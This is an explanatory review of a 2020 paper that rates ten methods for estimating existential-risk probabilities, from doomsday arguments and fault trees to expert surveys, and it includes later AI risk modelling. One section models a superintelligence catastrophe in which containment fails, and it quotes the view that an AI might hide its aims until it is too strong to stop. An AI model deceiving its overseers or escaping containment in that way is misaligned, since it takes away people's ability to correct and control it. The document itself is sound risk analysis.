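# Beard, Rowe and Fox's 2020 Evaluation of Methods for Quantifying Existential Hazards

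## What the paper set out to judge, and by which criteria

An existential hazard is an event or process, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Dozens of published works give figures for the likelihood of such hazards. The figures differ enormously, and so do the methods behind them. Some works count past eruptions, some poll experts at a conference, and some simply state a figure. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...* (Beard, Rowe and Fox 2024, first published in the journal *Futures* in 2020) collects these claims, sorts their methods into ten kinds and rates each kind on four criteria. It offers no estimate of its own.

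Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can measure its frequency. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that theories about the end of the world are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". They add that a global catastrophe usually requires a trigger, a way for the damage to spread worldwide, and a failure to contain it. The danger therefore depends on how social, environmental and economic systems interact, and these systems are hard to model.

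### The case for using numbers at all

Some futurists map several possible futures and trace where present decisions might lead, without settling on one forecast. Beard and colleagues accept this approach but think that people who want to reduce existential risk must also decide which hazards deserve research and money, and weigh one risk against another. For example, an experiment that makes an influenza virus more transmissible may help researchers prepare for a natural pandemic, but it may also cause a pandemic itself. Whether to allow it depends on which effect is larger, and a regulator cannot determine that from a set of scenarios. Beard and colleagues therefore want scenarios combined into an integrated assessment, though they admit that such assessments are at an early stage.

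Beard gave a more personal reason in an interview, Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*. Beard works on population ethics, which compares the value of possible future populations. Its theories take levels of risk as inputs, and Beard said that "nobody else is providing these numbers".

The argument is stronger for trade-offs than for priorities. An earlier version of the work, Rowe and Beard's *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (2018), separated three uses of a probability claim. Prediction, for instance for insurance or cost-benefit analysis, needs an accurate figure. Setting priorities may need only a ranking of catastrophes by probability. Coordination needs even less, only a rough upper or lower bound that everyone accepts. Rowe and Beard also warned that an overconfident figure can lead to a worse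 outcome than no figure. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* develops that worry for a single hazard. It grants that governments must prioritise but treats the available figures as speculation disguised by "pseudo-quantification". Beard and colleagues also criticise many published figures, but they expect people to keep producing and quoting them, so it is worth knowing which methods deserve any trust.

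### How the paper came about

In an earlier paper, *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013), Tonn and Stiefel complained that no existing estimate of extinction risk rested on a rigorous and suitable method. They compared seven methods, from asking someone for an estimate to running computer models of many possible worlds, on nine criteria that included effort, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other contexts. Beard and colleagues describe that comparison as made "from an ideal perspective" and endorse most of its recommendations. Their own survey instead starts from published claims.

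Rowe and Beard's 2018 working paper included a first table of ratings, which covered eight methods. Fox joined them for the journal article, which appeared online in December 2019 and then in volume 115 of *Futures*. It has also been openly available since September 2024 as chapter 6 of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. Beard is a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. At the time of the reprint, Rowe was a lecturer in philosophy at King's College London and Fox was a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford.

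### The claims behind the evaluation

For the 2018 version, Rowe and Beard started from three catalogues: a list of resources on existential risk, the bibliography of a 2015 report on global challenges, and an early version of a semi-automated database of relevant publications. They then followed citations and asked colleagues. This is a sensible way to find work that researchers in the field already read, but it probably misses estimates they have never noticed.

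The finished collection covers 13 kinds of hazard, but its exact size is slightly unclear. Beard and colleagues count 67 claims in the chapter's highlights and 66 sources in its text, while Aird (2020), who built a public database of existential-risk estimates, refers to entries numbered up to 67 in the paper's appendix. One publication can also count as several sources. In the reprint's notes, a 2008 survey of conference participants has five source numbers, apparently because it covered several hazards.

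The paper's best-known statistic is that 45 per cent of its 66 sources relied at least partly on the subjective opinion of the author or of others, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. If the percentage follows the numbering in the notes, one survey counts five times. Every source on artificial intelligence fell into the subjective group. The qualifier "at least partly" matters here, because researchers have also drawn a fault tree for AI, a diagram that works back from a failure to its possible causes.

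Some of the figures in the collection were not meant as predictions. The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change used a probability of extinction to justify a discount rate, the rate at which an analyst marks down future benefits. Rowe and Beard list the resulting figure, 10 per cent by the end of the century, as an estimate made for coordination. Aird left it out of the database because Stern had not meant it as an estimate. Aird also disputes a remark in the appendix that the 2008 survey set no time frame for its predictions, since the survey's wording seems to refer to the period before 2100. These problems are a reason to check any figure from the collection against its original source.

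### Two meanings of probability

On the frequentist account, a probability reflects how often something happens in repeated observations. In an example from Hear This Idea, someone who plays an unfamiliar slot machine 1,000 times and wins 200 times can put the chance of winning at about 20 per cent. The example then turns to a machine that nobody has ever played. Most of the worrying existential hazards resemble this second machine, because there are no repeated observations from which to estimate their probability.

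On the Bayesian account, a probability is a degree of belief. One begins with a prior, the probability one assigns before taking the evidence into account, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Bayes' rule lets people reason about events without precedent, but the answer then depends on their prior, the probability they assigned to the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Suppose some evidence is three times as likely if a hazard is serious as if it is not. A person with a prior of 1 per cent would move to about 3 per cent, while a person with a prior of 20 per cent would move to about 43 per cent. Plenty of further evidence would bring their estimates together, but it is seldom available in this field.

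Bayesian probability dominates the study of existential risk, while frequentist approaches remain common in public health. Beard and colleagues discuss the two interchangeably because they want to judge methods that produce either kind of probability. The drawback for readers is that the same collection gives both an eruption rate from the geological record and one scholar's degree of belief as percentages.

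### What the paper counts, and what it leaves out

Beard, Rowe and Fox use "existential risk" very broadly, to cover human extinction, civilisational collapse and any major catastrophe commonly associated with them. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a later review, limits the term for its purposes to scenarios that relate to extinction. The broad use lets Beard and colleagues compare methods from many disciplines, but it also means that the claims in their collection do not all concern the same event.

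Beard, Rowe and Fox also examine only methods for estimating a threat's probability, although its risk is that probability multiplied by its expected severity. (Seth Baum's reply, published the same year, gives severity a larger place.) This restriction leaves a lot open. According to Rowe and Beard, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 report on global challenges gave a 5 per cent chance, over the next 100 years, of a nuclear war that could set off a chain of events ending in permanent collapse or extinction. It gave a 0.005 per cent chance, a thousand times lower, of a nuclear war that actually ended that way.

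Beard, Rowe and Fox generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing a risk about as much as they did when it was assessed. An estimate from 2008, for example, is based on the precautions of 2008. They need some such assumption because an alarming estimate may prompt people to reduce the risk, which would make the estimate wrong. They suspect that the assumption usually overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, though economic development can also make global systems more fragile.

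### The criteria, the scale and the ten methods

Each criterion comes with three considerations.

| Criterion | Question about the method | Considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Does it make good use of the limited evidence? | Access to a broad range of information and expertise; a suitable way of turning this into a final judgement; ease of adding new information or combining judgements |
| Uncertainty | Does it handle the field's considerable uncertainty well? | Opportunities to quantify confidence; any tendency to ignore or compound sources of uncertainty; help in identifying and overcoming bias |
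| Accessibility | Can small, interdisciplinary research groups apply it? | Time needed; expertise needed to lead the work; other barriers |
| Utility | Do the results serve policy and communication? | Credibility with scientists and non-scientists; useful quantified information; further insight into the risk and how to manage it |

The scale has four points: Very Low, Low, Medium and High. High is always good, so a method with high accessibility is easy to use. Beard and colleagues don't weight the criteria or combine them into a total score, because the importance of each depends on why someone wants the estimate.

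They apply the scale to these ten methods:

- analytical approaches, which argue from general premises such as humanity's place in its own history
- extrapolation and toy modelling, which turn past data into a probability through one or two assumptions
- fault trees
- Bayesian networks, which link variables by conditional probabilities and can represent causes that depend on each other
- adapting large-scale models, such as those of the climate
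- individual subjective opinion
- aggregated opinion surveys, which take a simple median or mean of experts' answers
- weighted aggregation, which lets some people's judgements count for more
- enhanced solicitation, which improves expert judgement through training, better questions or structured discussion
- prediction markets, in which people trade on outcomes

Some ratings straddle two points, and some carry an asterisk. The reprinted table has no key, but the asterisk evidently marks a rating in which Beard, Rowe and Fox have less confidence, because in the text they describe five of the seven marked ratings as less certain. They express the same doubt about their rating for the rigour of enhanced solicitation, but it has no asterisk.

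### How much weight the ratings can bear

Beard and colleagues call their assessment informal. They say that "some evaluators" viewed weighted aggregation slightly more favourably than the final rating suggests, so several people evidently took part. The chapter omits how many there were, whether they scored separately and how they settled differences, and it contains no measure of their agreement. These omissions are a little awkward because Beard and colleagues urge others to set out their reasoning and state their uncertainty. They refer readers to Appendix B of the journal version for a summary of the evaluation, which is worth consulting before relying on any single rating.

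In 2018 Rowe and Beard rated individual opinion High for handling uncertainty, but in the later paper it is rated Very Low. Extrapolation from data fell from High to Low for rigour. Changed definitions may explain much of this. Under the 2018 criterion for uncertainty, a method scored well if it could still produce useful results when little was known, which individual opinion can always do. The later criterion covers stated confidence and bias. So the ratings depend heavily on the wording of the criteria, and a one-point gap between two methods means little.

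Accuracy is not a separate consideration among the twelve, although Tonn and Stiefel had included it in other contexts. Nobody can check a method's record on extinction, but several of the ten methods have a record on other questions, and Beard, Rowe and Fox cite such records when they discuss individual methods. Readers cannot tell how much these records affected the ratings.

### Putting the questions to one estimate

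The paper rates methods, and any method can be used well or badly, so its criteria are more useful as a list of questions when judging a single estimate. A convenient example is the 18 per cent figure that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom obtained from a survey of AI experts, which Rowe and Beard describe in some detail.

Respondents in the survey had to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. They then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The worst outcome received a mean share of 18 per cent. That figure is therefore conditional on the assumption and isn't tied to any date. Rowe and Beard summarise it as the probability of extinction, which is narrower than the wording respondents saw.

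Judging the survey's rigour means asking who answered and how the organisers combined the answers. They approached 550 people, and 170 replied, about 31 per cent. Some of these came from conferences on artificial general intelligence and its risks, so they had presumably taken the idea seriously already. The organisers also used a mean, which a few high answers can pull well above the median. If nine people answer 5 per cent and one answers 95, the mean is 14 and the median is 5. A later survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported a median of 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome. The gap between that figure and the earlier survey's mean of 18 per cent may come partly from the choice of average and partly from the choice of people.

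One question under the uncertainty criterion is whether respondents could express doubt about their own numbers. They had to give a single percentage for each outcome, with no range, so the spread of answers would show how much they disagreed with each other but not how unsure each of them was. The mean also leaves out the 380 people who did not reply, which adds further uncertainty.

The survey does well on accessibility, since a small team can send out a questionnaire. It is useful to ask here whether the same team could have managed something better, such as a broader list of experts or a request for reasons.

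Utility depends on the decision at hand. Someone who wants to compare the risks from AI and asteroids this century cannot use the 18 per cent directly. They would first need a probability that human-level machine intelligence arrives by 2100. If they chose 50 per cent, and assumed that the date of arrival doesn't affect the outcome, they would get 9 per cent. Even that figure would include any resulting catastrophe that came after 2100. A policymaker who accepted the number would still not know how the catastrophe might come about, or which measures would make it less likely.

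## Estimating from arguments, past events and models

Five of the ten methods start from an argument, a historical record or a model, though all of them need human judgement somewhere along the way. Beard and colleagues rate them as follows:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
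| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium (less certain) |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium (less certain) |
| Adapting large models | High | High | Very Low | High |

### Analytical arguments

An analytical argument derives a probability from a general premise, without evidence about any particular hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument, which assumes that people alive today occupy no special place in human history. Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie developed different versions of it.

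Gott treats the present as a random point in humanity's total lifespan, which gives a 2.5 per cent chance that it falls in the last fortieth. In that case, humanity's past is at least 39 times as long as its future. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, so there is a 2.5 per cent chance that it has less than about 5,100 years left (200,000 divided by 39).

On the same premise, the chance that humanity ends within the next t years is t / (200,000 + t), or about 0.05 per cent for a century. Fergus Simpson's version of the argument gives a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, which compounds to about 18 per cent over a century. Much of a gap like this can come from counting births instead of years. With round figures of 100 billion people born so far and 130 million births a year, Gott's formula gives between 11 and 12 per cent for the next century.

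Neither calculation uses information about nuclear weapons, viruses or AI, so learning more about these hazards cannot improve the result. This largely explains the three Very Low ratings. Analysts could at least show how the result changes under different assumptions, but Beard and colleagues find that they seldom do. The paper retains these arguments only as a source of priors. Even a slightly better prior is useful, because evidence about extinction is too sparse to correct a poor one.

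Presenting the method's output as a forecast misuses it. It also helps to check that a cited argument exists. Several publications cite a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani for an estimate based on the apparent absence of alien civilisations, but the paper was never published and Beard and colleagues could not find a copy online.

### Past events and toy models

The simplest way to extrapolate is to count how often something has happened and assume the rate will hold. Two eruptions of a given size in 100,000 years would mean a 0.002 per cent chance of one each year. Researchers have done this for asteroids, supervolcanoes, space weather and nuclear war. The count is partly subjective, because somebody has to interpret the record. For example, existential-risk researchers often cite Decker's rate for supervolcanic eruptions, but many volcanologists find it pessimistic.

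If no recorded event is large enough, some toy models estimate the frequency of huge events from that of smaller ones by assuming that event sizes follow a particular statistical distribution. The choice of distribution can matter more than the data. Suppose events with at least one million deaths happen every 10 years on average, and those with at least two million every 20 years. Both a power law and an exponential distribution fit these figures exactly. Under the power law, each doubling in size doubles the average wait, so an event with at least 64 million deaths happens every 640 years. Under the exponential distribution, each extra million deaths doubles the wait, so the same event happens about every 90 billion billion years. The studies that Beard and colleagues collected include power laws for deaths from biological attacks and an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza.

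A toy model can also split an unprecedented event into a chain of more familiar ones and multiply their conditional probabilities:

P(pandemic) = P(laboratory infection) × P(pandemic | laboratory infection)

Suppose a laboratory had a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection each year, and one infection in ten led to a pandemic. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.02 per cent chance of a pandemic each year. These inputs are invented, but Lipsitch and Inglesby used this kind of calculation for experiments that alter influenza viruses, and so did Fouchier. They applied the same model to the same risk, yet their results differ by a factor of more than ten million. If that disagreement were split equally between two probabilities, each would differ by a factor of about 3,000. Choosing the inputs is harder than multiplying them. Fouchier argued, for instance, that anyone who uses old accident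 data must allow for rising safety standards. A reader who finds one such estimate therefore has reason to look for a second before using it.

Chains also make it easy to mishandle ranges. Suppose each of two links has a probability between 1 and 10 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range from 0.01 to 1 per cent. This is too wide, because both links would have to be extreme in the same direction to reach either end. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range is about 0.02 to 0.5 per cent. A range calculated from past data can instead be too narrow, because it leaves out changes in the world. David Manheim notes that global travel, megacities and factory farming may have made pandemics more likely than they were in the past.

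The record of past events also cannot include any that would have prevented humans from existing, such as an asteroid wiping out their ancestors. Every species that studies its own past will find no such event, whether the true rate is high or low. This gap is called the anthropic shadow, and a longer record does not remove it. Most estimates ignore it, though Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for it in their work on particle physics experiments.

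Ordinary rare events can also be missing from the record by luck. The risk modeller Gordon Woo gives the example of an asteroid impact of a certain size that has a probability of 0.004 each year. The chance of no such impact in a century is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67 per cent, so an analyst who only counts impacts will probably conclude that the rate is zero. Woo recommends counting near misses as well. A circle with ten times the Earth's radius has 100 times the area, so about 40 such asteroids should pass through it in a century, ignoring gravity. An analyst who sees 40 can divide by 100 to get the right rate of 0.4 impacts a century. Near misses in nuclear history are harder to use, because nobody knows how many to expect for each nuclear war.

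Beard and colleagues rate the method Low on everything except accessibility. They worry that it seems most useful to people who are overconfident about the historical record. Two bad signs are a single figure with no range, second distribution or discussion of missing events, and selective evidence. For example, Martin Hellman, who estimated the chance of nuclear war through a chain of four events, openly chose his evidence to avoid looking "alarmist".

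### When the argument itself is wrong

Very small probabilities have a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put into a formula. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

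Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

An assumed error rate of one in a thousand is modest. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors. They suggest judging a particular argument by asking separately whether its theory is adequate, whether the model built on that theory is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct.

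The correction matters only for tiny estimates. Adding one in 100,000 doubles an estimate of 0.001 per cent but raises one of 10 per cent only to 10.001 per cent. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, P(X | not A), is usually little more than a guess, so the formula is better at showing that an estimate of one in a billion is overconfident than at supplying a replacement. A second, independent argument for safety helps more, because both would have to fail.

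### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts from the failure and works backwards. At an "and" gate, every cause below must occur. At an "or" gate, one is enough. Take an invented case in which a dangerous virus causes an outbreak if it escapes from a laboratory *and* local health authorities fail to contain it. It can escape through an infected worker (2 per cent a year) *or* a broken air filter (1 per cent). If the causes are independent, the calculation is:

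- escape: 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 2.98 per cent, or about 3 per cent
- outbreak: 3 per cent × a 10 per cent chance that containment fails = 0.3 per cent

Now suppose that the same government supervises the laboratory and the health authorities, and that its oversight is weak in one year out of ten. In a weak year, the virus has a 21 per cent chance of escaping and containment has a 55 per cent chance of failing. In a normal year, the figures are 1 and 5 per cent. The averages are still 3 and 10 per cent, so the tree gives 0.3 per cent. But the true answer is (0.1 × 0.21 × 0.55) + (0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05), which is 1.2 per cent. The shared cause makes an outbreak four times as likely as the tree implies, even though every number in the tree is right. At an "or" gate, a shared cause lowers the probability instead. If the filter broke only in years when a worker was also infected, the chance of escape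 would be 2 per cent rather than 3.

A Bayesian network handles this by adding "quality of oversight" as a variable that influences both escape and containment. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. If an escape occurs, updating the network with Bayes' rule raises the probability of weak oversight from 10 to 70 per cent, and the probability that containment fails from 10 to 40 per cent.

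This explains most of the difference in the ratings. Bayesian networks get High for uncertainty, and fault trees get Low. The networks are less accessible, though, because somebody must supply all the conditional probabilities, and a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them. When data are scarce, the modeller's priors can determine the result. Beard and colleagues like both methods for showing where an intervention would help, but they are less sure of the Medium rating for utility, because a model that misrepresents reality may give decision-makers false confidence. In a fault tree, one warning sign is a reassuringly small number that comes from multiplying the probabilities of many supposedly independent causes. With a network, it is worth changing the priors to see whether the conclusion holds.

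### A fault tree for superintelligence

The AI example in the collection comes from Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They simplified a larger tree from Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). In their version, catastrophe requires six things:

1. An AI that improves itself to superintelligence is possible.
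2. Somebody builds one and it does improve itself.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Humans fail to give it safe goals.
5. It fails to give itself safe goals.
6. No other agent deters it.

Every gate is an "and", so the probability of catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities. Baum and colleagues set the first, second and sixth to 1 for convenience. They used the other three to represent a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks that an AI might hide its aims until it is too strong to stop, while Goertzel expects it to reveal them before then. The two also disagree about how hard it is to teach an AI human values and whether an AI with bad values would keep them.

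| Condition | Value for Bostrom | Value for Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |

The combined values multiply to about 0.25. Bostrom's values alone give 0.51, and Goertzel's give 0.1.

This estimate rests almost entirely on opinion. Baum and colleagues chose the six values themselves, based on their reading of what the two men had written, and set the weights according to their own view of who was right. They say they made the estimates with little effort and mainly for illustration. They also think 0.25 is probably too high, potentially by several orders of magnitude, because it is not certain that anyone will build such an AI. If the second condition had a probability of 0.1, the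 result would fall to 2.5 per cent. The fault tree breaks one large opinion into several smaller ones, so AI still belongs in the group of hazards with purely subjective estimates.

That is still an improvement, because readers can now see where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree. Bostrom's total is about five times Goertzel's. Containment accounts for a factor of only 1.2, and the two conditions about goals account for the rest. Readers can also replace an input they distrust. The low weight on Bostrom's view of containment reflected the AI of 2017, which seemed far from able to deceive people. Reversing that weight raises the combined total only from 0.25 to 0.29.

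The tree also shares the laboratory example's weakness. Isolating an AI from the world should make containment more likely to succeed, but it may also give the AI less opportunity to learn human values. Baum and colleagues discuss this trade-off but do not account for it when they multiply the probabilities.

### Adapting large models

Some researchers adapt existing detailed models to study catastrophes. They have used pandemic models to study a modern Spanish flu, climate models for extreme warming and astronomical models for impacts from space. Beard and colleagues rate this approach High for rigour, uncertainty and utility when it is done well, because a good adaptation keeps the strengths of the original model. They rate its accessibility Very Low because only someone who understands the model deeply can alter it without breaking it. Such people mostly work outside the study of existential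 risk and may know less about that kind of risk.

Some authors take one of two shortcuts instead of adapting a model carefully. They either read the chance of disaster straight from the model's stated uncertainty, or decide that one parameter is wrong and "correct" the final output, as Beard and colleagues say some have done with the climate projections of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Both shortcuts are risky because most modellers did not design their models for catastrophes. If one climate simulation in twenty shows extreme warming, the chance of extreme warming might be 5 per cent, or the model might stop working under those conditions. An author who reports the 5 per cent without addressing the second possibility has probably not understood the model well enough to adapt it.

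### AI risk models since 2020

Beard and colleagues found no direct use of Bayesian networks for existential risk. Researchers have since applied several of these methods to AI, though mostly for smaller harms.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the techniques of nuclear and aerospace engineering. An engineer can list the parts of a power grid and combine their known failure rates. Because a modern AI system has no such parts and may fail in ways that no fault tree includes, they ask assessors to trace paths from an AI's abilities to harm in society, and to estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. This is a sensible response to thin evidence, although assessors must still use their judgement to choose a band.

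A more ambitious attempt came in December 2025 from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Break each into four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these factors without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, mainly scores on standard tests.
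5. Ask experts how each factor would change if an AI could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by drawing thousands of random values from the experts' ranges.

Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, a structured way of questioning experts, for the fifth step. The sixth step uses a simplified Bayesian network, built largely from pieces of fault trees, which doesn't represent every dependence. For example, more people will presumably attempt attacks if attacks become more likely to succeed, but the model does not link the two. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the damage. This is a serious limitation for studying existential hazards. The method is also hardly accessible, since one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

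The same group applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine models and measured harm as economic damage. In seven of the models, the best AI of the time increased the estimated risk. All four factors contributed, and none dominated across the scenarios. But nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and the researchers used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates at scale. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their results are more useful for finding disagreements and comparing the steps of an attack.

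Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a larger role for Bayesian networks in judging when an AI system is approaching an unacceptable level of risk. They prefer networks to fault trees because new evidence can update the whole model. They call the use of networks in AI risk management "underexplored" and offer a plan with a worked discussion of phishing rather than a finished estimate.

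Later in 2026, several people from both projects reported on a workshop with 22 experts. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), says that researchers do not agree on which type of model suits which risk. Most models assume that their inputs are independent, usually without justification. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the assumption can understate the chance that an attack succeeds at every step. Modelling the dependencies takes a lot of work, because even ten inputs form 45 pairs. Most models are also static, although attackers and defenders keep adapting. Because any set of scenarios covers only part of what could happen, many totals may be best read as lower bounds.

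Validation is the hardest problem because the catastrophes that matter most have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several different models and checking whether they at least rank the possible countermeasures in the same order. They also suggest testing single inputs, for instance with trials that measure how much an AI helps novice hackers. Such a trial could show that an input is wrong, but it would not test the estimated probability of the whole catastrophe.

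## Estimating from expert judgement and markets

The other five methods take their figures from people, whether one person or many. They matter most for AI, because every AI source in the collection relied at least partly on opinion. Beard and colleagues rate them as follows:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
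| Aggregated opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium (less certain) | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | High/Medium (less certain) | Medium (less certain) | Low | Medium (less certain) |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

### Individual judgement

In this approach, one person thinks about a hazard and states a probability. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century. Others, such as Clark Chapman on asteroids, first present a lot of evidence but use no particular method to turn it into a probability. Some figures are close to arbitrary. Aird quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on an estimate of the damage from misaligned AI: "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

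Beard and colleagues borrow from Tonn and Stiefel several ways to show the reasoning behind an estimate. One is to split the total risk into separate threats and estimate each. The philosopher Toby Ord did something like this in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk over a century at about 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and less for other hazards, for a total of about 17 per cent. A reader who would halve the AI figure can see that the total falls to about 12 per cent.

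A more demanding technique weighs each piece of evidence separately. In an illustration by Beard and colleagues, human adaptability gives 30 per cent support to the view that humanity will survive the next 1,000 years and 10 per cent to the view that it will not, leaving 60 per cent uncommitted. Suppose the spread of dangerous technology gives 20 per cent to survival and 30 per cent to extinction, leaving 50 per cent uncommitted. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine such weights, multiplies each weight from one piece of evidence by each weight from the other, discards the products of contradictory pairs and rescales the rest. The result is 37 per cent for survival, 29 per cent for extinction and 34 per cent uncommitted, so the probability of extinction lies between 29 and 63 per cent. Anyone who rejects one piece of evidence can remove it and recalculate.

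An assessor can also sample scenarios. They imagine one way humanity could die out, then judge how typical it is of all possible futures and of those that end in extinction. They repeat this until they have covered most of the ways they can think of, then estimate what share of all futures ends in extinction. The method misses any scenario the assessor has not imagined.

Beard and colleagues complain that nobody had implemented any of these techniques well, though they require little more than writing down one's assumptions. A few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few estimators mention any training. Many put a precise number in vague language. Overconfidence is common and gets worse when people have attached their names to a figure. These problems explain the Very Low rating for uncertainty. Journalists and policymakers often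 welcome a famous scientist's estimate, but other scientists put little trust in it, so the rating for utility is Low.

### Opinion surveys

Asking many people can cancel out individual errors if their judgements are independent. Suppose each person has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A majority of three people will be right 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 people about 98 per cent of the time. But if all 101 took their answer from the same book, the majority would be right only 60 per cent of the time. Researchers on existential risk often know one another and often answer surveys at conferences, so their judgements may not be independent. Collecting answers anonymously and remotely only partly solves this problem.

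Surveys were the main method for estimating the risk from AI when Beard and colleagues wrote. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates were 19 per cent for human extinction before 2100 and 5 per cent for extinction caused by superintelligent AI. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

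In the next survey, which produced the 18 per cent mean, Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median respondent expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports. Beard and colleagues call the 2018 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which produced the 5 per cent median, the "honourable exception" to the generally poor standard of these surveys. Even in that survey, small changes in wording produced inconsistent answers about when advanced AI would arrive.

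*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a much larger survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The 1,321 who estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Like the earlier 18 per cent, these figures are not tied to any date. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

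The organisers had approached about 20,000 researchers, so only about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that for some questions respondents had to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task. His objection to those questions is fair, but it doesn't apply to the extinction question quoted above, which doesn't include that assumption.

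Another worry is that unconcerned people gave up halfway. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the organisation behind the survey, reports that 95 per cent of those who started it finished. Even if everyone who left had been among the least concerned, the median would still be 5 per cent. This is convincing for people who started the survey, but it does not cover people like Dietterich, who read the questions and refused.

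Estimates can vary greatly depending on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked a slightly altered version of the extinction question before the event, gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the question to 241 language models. The models' training text overlaps and probably includes earlier estimates, so their answers provide far less evidence than 241 independent opinions would.

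### Why medians do not combine

Surveys often ask for a chain of probabilities, and it is tempting to multiply the median answers. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that somebody builds superintelligence and the chance that it then causes extinction:

| Expert | Superintelligence | Extinction, given superintelligence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
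| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The product of the two medians is 0.25, but the median of the three products is 0.09. Two of the three experts think the probability of extinction is much lower than 0.25. Means have the same problem, since the product of the means is also 0.25 while the mean of the products is about 0.14. It is better to multiply each expert's answers before combining the results across experts. The same applies to AI risk models that take their inputs from experts.

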